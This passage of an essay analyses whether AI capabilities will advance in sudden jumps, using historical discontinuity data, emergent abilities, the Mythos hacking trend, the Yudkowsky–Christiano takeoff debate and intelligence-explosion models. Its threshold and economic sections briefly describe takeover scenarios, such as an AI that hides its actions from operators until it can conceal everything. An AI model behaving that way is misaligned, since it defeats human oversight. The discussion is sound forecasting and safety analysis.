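The choice of measure could lower the figure further. Doing all human mental work is much closer to AI's main purpose than to a side feature, and none of the six trends that tracked a product's main purpose had a large jump. But with only six trends, we would see no large jumps about 9% of the time even if a third of such trends had them.

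Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a very high bar for AI. METR's task lengths double every seven months, so the ten years of progress needed for even a moderate jump would be 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. AI would have to go from five-hour tasks to ones that take a person more than 350 working years. It could therefore go from well below human level to well above it in a single step without making a jump that AI Impacts would count. It would be more useful to know how often technologies jump ahead by a year or two, but Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps among the questions that the study left open.

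### When there is no earlier trend

AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to calculate a jump, so its base rates leave out anything that starts from zero. The number of words sent by transatlantic telegraph was zero until 1858, and extending that trend would never have given any other number. The researchers could measure the telegraph's jump only because ships had been carrying messages for centuries.

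AI Impacts argues that this omission doesn't matter much. If a new technology does something important, people have usually been pursuing the same goal by other means, so some broader measure should jump as well. For example, an AI with a new trait that could transform the economy would also be unusually good at turning resources into profit, which people have long tried to do.

That seems right for profit, but it doesn't settle which broader measure to use. The number of famous open problems in mathematics solved by AI was zero until it began solving them, so there is no earlier trend to compare its 2026 results with. The number solved each year by anyone, with or without AI, does have a history, and on that measure the jump would be finite. Whether AI made a leap could therefore depend on which measure is chosen, even if everyone agrees on what was proved.

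### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

AI Impacts' study includes two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The 2007 jump in computer chess stands out only because the rest of the record is so smooth. AlexNet, the photo-labelling program that made neural networks famous in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which covered just two years.

Most of the debate since then has been about language models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term *emergent* for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Scores were no better than chance until models reached a certain size, then rose rapidly. Also in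 2022, Ganguli and colleagues worried that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers mark the answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that sharp jumps on all-or-nothing measures turn into smooth curves when researchers look at the probabilities that a model gives to the right words. Arithmetic is a good illustration. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and it earns a mark only if all ten are right:

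| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

The top row rises fairly evenly. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think that the models couldn't add and then suddenly learned how.

This marking effect explains some emergent abilities but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount, rather than by the number of right answers. Performance still began to improve only once the models had become good enough at predicting text in general. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add long numbers. The models fell into two separate groups even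 on a continuous measure of error, whereas a marking effect alone should have produced a single spread.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a re-analysis of thousands of models on twelve standard tests. None of the tests showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. Each test covers many kinds of questions. If models learn to answer each kind abruptly but at different sizes, their total scores can still rise gradually. So narrow skills may appear suddenly while very broad abilities, such as human-level AI, don't.

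None of these results is measured in years, because the researchers compared models by size or by skill at predicting text. How sudden an emergent ability looks in practice depends on the size of the steps between models. If an ability develops as training computation grows tenfold, and each new model uses ten times as much as the last, users will find that one model lacks it and the next has it. If a company releases models in smaller steps, users will see the ability develop gradually.

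### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI ability, which makes it possible to apply AI Impacts' method to recent models. The main candidate for a jump is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Its o1 model scored 142.67 that December, six days after the best model of the older kind had scored 135.16. Epoch AI finds that models of the older kind improved by 6 points a year, so the jump was worth

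(142.67 − 135.16) / 6 ≈ 1.25 years

This is an eighth of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts, and it is a rough estimate because the margin of error on the older model's score alone spans more than 12 points.

The change in pace matters more than the jump. Reasoning models have raised the record by 14 points a year, so over three years they gain 24 points more than older models would have, about three times the original jump. Grace noticed a similar pattern in the historical data. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. For instance, a new material discovered in 1987 raised the highest temperature at which superconductors work by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump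 in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Reasoning models may not have caused the whole speed-up. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on the index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the data aren't precise enough to date the change that closely. On METR's measure of task length, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

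The speed-up may not be general either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found one on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can easily train models on them. Scores on the fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve in five attempts without outside tools, had risen at a constant rate.

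### Claude Mythos and the trend in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed how unusual these abilities were by combining about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later the same month, was about three months ahead.

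Early comparisons found little difference between the two models, partly because some testers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests. Epoch AI could see the gap only after researchers built harder tests. Tests can therefore hide a real jump when they are too easy, as well as make smooth progress look like a jump when they are all-or-nothing.

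It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help find them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that people had already examined with several AI tools.

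The size of the jump also depends on which companies' trend we extend. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relays a claim that, on Epoch AI's general index, the model was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not above the trend for all companies together. On this reading, Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Another researcher disputes that the analysis means much.

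### How smooth progress becomes a sudden arrival

Seven months is only about a seventeenth of what AI Impacts considers a moderate jump, but it can make a large practical difference in a field that moves this fast. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities double every four months. At that pace, they would more than triple in seven months.

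The podcaster Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical effects. Earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into a way of running their own code on someone else's computer, while Mythos Preview often could. A security team that worried only about working attacks would have seen very little for years and then a serious new threat.

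In the simplest model of sudden jumps, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, an underlying score rises smoothly and a task succeeds once the score passes a threshold. Success at a single task therefore always arrives suddenly, but the speed of the change across many tasks depends on how close together their thresholds are.

Suppose each job needs AI to reach a certain score, and the scores needed for different jobs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points. If AI improves by v points a year, the time it takes to go from being good enough for 10% of jobs to being good enough for 90% is

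2.56 × σ / v

| Spread of the scores needed (σ) | AI gains 6 points a year | AI gains 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 50 points | 21 years | 9 years |

Epoch AI measured the two speeds, one for the older kind of model and one for reasoning models. The two spreads are invented, because nobody has measured what score each job needs, or whether a single score is enough to tell if AI can do a job. In this example, the spread matters more than the speed. If most jobs need about the same level of ability, AI could go from replacing few people to replacing most of them within a year, without any jump in the underlying trend.

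People could foresee the missile jump by tracking rocket speeds, because physics fixes the speed a missile needs to cross an ocean. Epoch AI's index lets people track AI's progress in much the same way, but they don't know what score would signal a similar jump.

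## Testing the arguments that AI would be an exception

Technologies seldom make large jumps, so people who expect one from AI need a reason to think it is different. They have offered several arguments that AI has a gap to cross like the one between chemical and nuclear explosives, many of them from a debate that began in 2008.

### From UberTool to "Takeoff speeds"

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their predictions, Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself over weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else, an event he called "foom". Hanson expected progress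 to speed up across many AIs and their owners together, rather than within a single system.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

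Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because what his team produced, such as the mouse, did too little to improve its ability to produce more. AI might be different because a better AI could be a cleverer AI designer, while a better mouse doesn't make an engineer any cleverer.

In February 2018, Christiano argued for gradual change in his essay "Takeoff speeds". The same month, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) announced a list of arguments for a jump and asked readers to add to it. She didn't find any of them that compelling yet, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her. In 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, and the two then argued in a long online chat, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

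Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this one will have almost as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky mostly accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The arguments for a jump are attempts to explain why an AI that is nearly as good might have hardly any effect.

### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. The argument goes roughly like this:

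1. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, and by evolution's standards they separated recently.
2. Humans have flown to the Moon, and chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way there.
3. So a small improvement in a brain's design can bring a huge gain in what it can do, and AI developers may come across such an improvement.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second quadrupling led to mathematics and spaceships.

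Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, so a few simple changes might have made them far better at technology without being favored by selection. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had overlooked something obvious for years. AI companies are constantly trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to leave such large and easy gains for later.

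Yudkowsky answers that this doesn't explain why the gain was so broad. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. Because few genes changed, he concludes that there must be a compact way to become good at many things at once.

A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* distinguishes two assumptions that Christiano's reply depends on. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Nobody knows whether this is true, and it would be hard to test without breeding chimpanzees with such changes. The second is that people will keep finding the equivalent changes for AI as they become available, which is fairly plausible given the enormous effort now going into AI.

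AI Impacts suggests that humans may have succeeded mainly through language and other ways of sharing what they learn, rather than through the abilities of individual brains. If so, AI may not get the same sudden boost, because language models start out by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

Even if AI did repeat human evolution, the jump might not be instantaneous. About seven million years separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the 71 years since AI research began in 1955 is

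7 / 500 × 71 ≈ 1 year

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* rightly calls this comparison very forced. But if the comparison supports any speed, it suggests that AI would take about a year to go from chimpanzee to human level, rather than an afternoon.

### A single missing insight

Another argument for a jump is that general intelligence might depend on one simple idea that nobody has had yet. Whoever has it first would get far ahead, because everything built without it would be much worse. Yudkowsky gives the Wright brothers' plane and Bitcoin as examples. The plane wasn't a slightly larger version of one that almost flew, and no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions.

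AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. The argument therefore requires evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, which is some evidence of this, but that point repeats the ape argument.

Christiano thinks a small idea can transform a field when hardly anyone is working on it, but that this becomes rare once a big industry is spending money on the search. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky about whether the industry could have missed a secret, he compares machine learning to semiconductors, where it takes a great deal of work to do much better than the competition. He similarly attributes the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, which produced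 a jump of a few years' progress.

Yudkowsky doubts that investment is ever spread so evenly. The world spent heavily on transport before the Wright Flyer, and on weapons before the first nuclear reactor, but very little of that money went to the approach that worked. Investors could similarly put a trillion dollars into AI while spending almost nothing on the crucial idea.

He has a point, and it may be stronger now that developers have become more alike. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes how they have largely settled on neural networks, and on one type, the transformer, in particular. When developers share an approach, an insight that lies outside it is more likely to stay undiscovered. But the shared approach has also produced AI that solves famous mathematical problems and does days' worth of programming. A missing insight would have to produce a jump from that level, so it would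 have less to add than in 2008.

### Spare hardware

Developers may need far more computing power to find and train a human-level AI than to run it. If so, when they succeed they will already have enough machines to run a huge number of copies, or a few copies extremely fast. The world would then go from having no human-level AI to having millions of copies almost immediately.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as smart as a human, and that a 1996 model might be enough. On that view, the world already had plenty of hardware and lacked only the right program.

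Copying a trained AI model can make the effects of a jump in capability larger, but it doesn't cause the jump. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 machines, and each copy of the finished model needs ten. The company can run 1,000 copies as soon as training ends, but it could already run 1,000 copies of the previous model. If the old model did 80% as much useful work, switching to the new one raises the total by a quarter. AI Impacts makes the same point about audio players. Anyone can copy a new one onto millions of computers, but those computers already have one that is slightly worse.

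AI Impacts also asks why anyone would leave so much hardware unused. If more computing power makes AI much better, developers should already be buying as much as they can.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the computing power used to train AI doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that this growth was nearly always essential to better performance. That is 16 doublings in eight years, or an increase by a factor of about 65,000. The paper therefore concludes that Hanson was right and Yudkowsky wrong about how much hardware matters.

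But spare hardware can reappear if somebody finds a method that needs a hundredth of the computing power, because every existing data centre can then suddenly do a hundred times as much with it. We can learn little from the years up to 2020 about a period in which most progress comes from better methods.

### Thresholds

The remaining argument allows AI itself to improve smoothly:

1. Some abilities are almost worthless until they reach a certain level, and then extremely valuable or dangerous.
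2. AI may have to reach such a level before it can transform the economy or take power.
3. So a smooth improvement in AI could have a sudden effect on the world.

AI Impacts gives the example of boats that get slightly better each year until one can reach the next island. In Yudkowsky's more sinister example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will hold back, because they would catch it. If its ability then rises slightly, so that it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to wait and its behaviour changes completely.

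He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases others. If each releases 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 rounds about one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If each releases 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same 10,000 rounds. Whether self-improvement works like this depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

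Economics provides a good reply, at least for abilities that people want to buy. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, but today's bullets travel at 100. AI Impacts argues that manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make a gun that passes the threshold. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay so much more for the better gun that value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as theory and doesn't know how well it holds in practice. The argument also applies only if people know about the threshold and are willing to pay to reach it, so it doesn't cover an ability like perfectly deceiving an AI's own operators, which no company is racing to build.

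"Human level" isn't a sharp threshold, because people differ greatly in skill and AI overtakes them at different tasks in different years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. An AI could likewise do two-thirds of AI research, and be very useful, long before it could do all of it.

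This is the hardest of the four arguments to dismiss, because it is compatible with every smooth trend in AI. Yudkowsky complains that a smooth trend is of little use unless you know where the thresholds lie on it, which you could learn only by watching the same thing happen on other planets. Christiano answers that he is happy to make predictions about jobs or money instead, and that anyone who rejects those measures should propose another.

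### When the world economy doubles

Christiano's own measure is the total output of the world economy. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which gives the following growth rates:

| Output doubles in | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
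|---|---|---|
| 25 years (current pace) | 2.8% | 12% |
| 8 years | 9% | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% | 300% |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,500% |

Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, 25 years of growth would happen in four. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes this scenario as much faster than any mainstream view.

History offers some support for his pattern. AI Impacts looked for occasions when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, for instance, output seems to have doubled in a thousand years, although it had never before doubled within four thousand. The rule has therefore held for about five thousand years. (Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, so the early figures are very rough.)

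Christiano was far from certain that the rule would hold for AI, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. After the debate, Metaculus users lowered their estimate of the chance of the slow takeoff he expected by about 4%, to 69%.

Yudkowsky's main objection is to watching economic output, which he expects to stay close to its trend until AI kills everyone. He argues that rules and bureaucracy limit growth, so smarter machines won't increase it much. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, for example, and most of the delay comes afterwards. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous wouldn't have to wait for approval. If he is right, Christiano's measure would show that the takeoff was fast only when it was too late to act.

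### Fast without a jump

Many people take a middle view, expecting AI to improve continuously but so steeply that the absence of a sudden jump offers little comfort. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which has no breaks in its surface but is still dangerous to ski down.

In a report published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts from AI that could readily do 20% of the thinking people are paid for, measured by economic value. He then estimates how much more *effective compute* developers would need to train AI that could do all of it. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the calculations a program needs counts the same as doubling the hardware. He expects the step from 20% to 100% to take about three years, and significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year.

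A takeoff like this could fail Christiano's definition of "slow" without containing any jump. If world output grows by 3% one year and the growth rate then doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%, output rises by a factor of 2.2 over the last four years, before it has doubled in any single year, so the takeoff is slow. If the growth rate instead quadruples every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, output more than doubles in the final year but rises by only 76% in the four years before it (counting an extra year at 3% at the start). That takeoff is fast, even though growth followed one simple rule throughout. The definition measures speed, so failing it doesn't mean that somebody found a missing insight.

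Christiano expects extremely fast progress eventually. He says AI will at some point double the overall speed of AI research, and that the next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three months. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how much AI will already have changed the world by then. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds.

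### What each side expected to see

Both men wanted predictions that could show who was right before the end. They found this difficult, because Yudkowsky's view allows almost anything to happen until an AI becomes powerful enough to take over. The chat still contains some real differences:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Start out nearly useless and improve steadily; worth under $10 million a year at first, then doubling every year | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two |
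| Money | Trillions of dollars of investment, and probably of revenue, before takeoff | Very hard to reach, since regulation blocks most uses |
| Rivals | Too much competition for a small project to pull far ahead | The decisive system may be an odd prototype that few others were trying to build |
| AI improving AI | Significant help for years before AI takes over the work | Perhaps a month, or an hour, between mediocre and great |
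| World output | Very likely a year of 10% growth before the end | Roughly on trend until the end |

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the money in AI than the table might suggest. Yudkowsky said that AI companions could become a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years. He could also imagine the work leading to AGI taking place during an investment boom, though he thought this less likely.

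### What happened from 2023 to 2026

Competition near the frontier supports Christiano and Hanson. In hacking, even Claude Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of the model OpenAI released later in April 2026, far less than the lead a single AI would need to outgrow the rest of the world.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggests why leads have stayed small. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be too different to share improvements easily. Hanson thought designs would converge, as they do in most industries, and that sharing would become easy. Hanson was right, since a better transformer now helps with speech, images and text. The assessment credits Yudkowsky on other points, such as predicting that AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains, but judges that Hanson probably did a little better overall. A large lead could still emerge, particularly if AI starts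 to do most of the research inside one company.

The revenue figures also support Christiano's view, though he was much too cautious about the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. If coding assistants had earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled every year, they would have earned $160 million in 2026. Coding would have to make up less than 0.2% of the two companies' revenue for that figure to be right. Yudkowsky can fairly say that he allowed for a hundred-billion-dollar industry, but the source of the revenue fits his view less well. The general-purpose models that earn it are also the closest to human level, and so far no strange prototype from outside the main industry has overtaken them.

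The most direct evidence against Yudkowsky is that AI has been moderately useful for improving AI for years, whereas he thought the stage of mediocre self-improvement might last a month or less. Programmers have had AI coding assistants since 2021. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, which resembles the milestone Christiano described, though he meant the whole field and not one company. Yudkowsky could reply that today's systems help people do research but don't yet redesign themselves, so the stage he described hasn't begun.

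World output so far favours neither side. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is less than a thousandth of annual world output, which is more than $100 trillion, and growth is nowhere near 10%. Yudkowsky expected no large effect at any stage, while Christiano expected one only when AI was considerably more powerful. People who doubt that AI will ever transform the economy also expected no large effect so far. It would be evidence for Yudkowsky if AI could do nearly all mental work and economic growth still hardly changed.

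Models that companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, fit Yudkowsky's expectation that prototypes would be well ahead of products. Holding them back affects how much warning the public gets, but it isn't evidence that the technology itself advances in jumps. Christiano had also said that the size of the steps people see would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release models.

The two eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky thought an early win somewhat more likely than Christiano did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the deadline as "before 2025", and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies' models reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Whatever the exact terms, an early gold mainly shows that progress was quick. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from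 the IMO* argues that it wasn't a jump in ability, because AI systems were already performing at about that level. In May, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad.

If the earliest forecasts are right, little time remains for a slow takeoff. Suppose economic output first doubles within a single year in 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years. If superintelligence arrives within a year, as Christiano now thinks it may, and output doubles in a single year soon afterwards, the takeoff will be fast by his definition, even if AI improved smoothly throughout.

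## Calculating whether AI research can speed itself up into a sudden rise

Whether AI research can run away like the reactor in Yudkowsky's comparison depends on r, the returns to research. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold for a runaway. Since November 2026 there has also been direct evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, though most of that evidence is secret.

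### Why the threshold is r = 1

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on a given set of computers. Let E be all the research that people and AI have done on that software so far. Modellers usually assume that, in suitable units,

S = E^r

so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of computers stays the same. Each time S doubles, AI works twice as fast. But improvements also get harder to find. To double S again, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

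2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
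| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 10 days | 21 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If spending on computers is constant, r is exactly 1 in Kurzweil's equations.

The model can't hold forever when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into the 17 months after the tenth, and software would become infinitely efficient. At some point r has to fall, and the size of the explosion depends on how far software can improve before then. A burst of fast progress is also possible with r below 1. If AI suddenly did the work of a million researchers, software might improve very quickly until the gains became too hard to find.

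### Estimates of r and the models that use them

Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly research on it has grown. If efficiency doubles every ten months and cumulative research doubles every twelve, r is 12/10 = 1.2. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says good estimates for frontier AI are hard to obtain. It reports that returns may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

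In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The range for r comes from later estimates by Ho and Whitfill and spans their central values for three areas of AI research. Such a fast rise seems to need either a high r or a short first doubling. With a first doubling of six months, the basic model reaches a tenfold pace after 19 months at r = 1.9, but after four years at r = 1.2.

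Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r isn't enough. In the basic model, a large number of weak AI systems can always replace a strong one, as though enough first-year students could outdo a great researcher. Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves, and the same computers have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

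The first of these limits can be calculated. Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, and σ how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited computing power, total research can be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people would do alone. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, that is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

Each factor has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from such ranges. The result depends mostly on how quickly efficiency has been improving. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the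 fifth with the fastest growth had one. Published measurements of that growth differ by a factor of ten, so better data could raise or lower the 49% substantially.

Davidson's 2023 model included hardware research, rising spending and AI that does only part of the work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models only the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. It starts when AI can do all AI research, holds computing power fixed, and varies the initial speed-up, the returns to research, and how far software is from its physical limits.

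The AI Futures Project's model starts earlier, with how much AI already helps programmers. In its simplest form, the help above the normal speed grows exponentially. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's estimates as a present speed of 2 times normal, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and 20 times normal for an automated coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

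log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. The full model also lets AI speed up its own improvement. That month the group added the time it takes to train a model, since a better algorithm does nothing until somebody has trained a system with it, and very fast takeoffs became less likely as a result.

### Whether experiments hold everything up

AI researchers have to test new ideas, and tests use computing power. If a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more machines for experiments, most of the researchers may have to wait to run theirs.

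How serious this is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much total research increases when only research labour increases, assuming labour and experiments matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
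| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

In the top row, adding AI researchers can at most double the pace of research, so the loop stalls whatever the value of r. In the middle row, the pace grows only with the square root of labour, so doubling efficiency makes research 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and an explosion requires an r above 2. If Ho and Whitfill's figures measure the returns to labour and experiments together, none of their central estimates is high enough for an explosion in this case.

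Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, which makes the objection much weaker. But the objection is stronger if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, because the same machines can run fewer useful tests as those runs grow.

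The main question is therefore whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Better software should also let each experiment use less computing power, which helps if experiments stay the same size but only offsets their growth if they have to get larger. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't resolve this question, because that model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments.

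In practice, computing power isn't fixed. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. That lets researchers run more experiments each year even if the software loop can't sustain itself. But steady growth in computing power supports steady progress rather than a sudden rise, and companies can't start building chip factories ten times faster within a few months.

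Training time is a separate limit. Large training runs can take three months or more, while the tenth doubling at r = 1.9 would take ten days. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, though Chan and colleagues are unsure how far that can go. They also point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software works, whereas progress in a field like biology may depend on slow physical experiments. An explosion in AI research might therefore take longer to reach other fields.

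### How much of the research AI already does

The basic model assumes that AI does everything, which isn't yet true anywhere. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

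That looks like an invitation to extrapolate. A straight line, at five percentage points a month, reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, passes 90% in January 2027. Five months of data can't tell us which to use. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

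How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the share of the work it does. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or lower, because people have to check what AI did.

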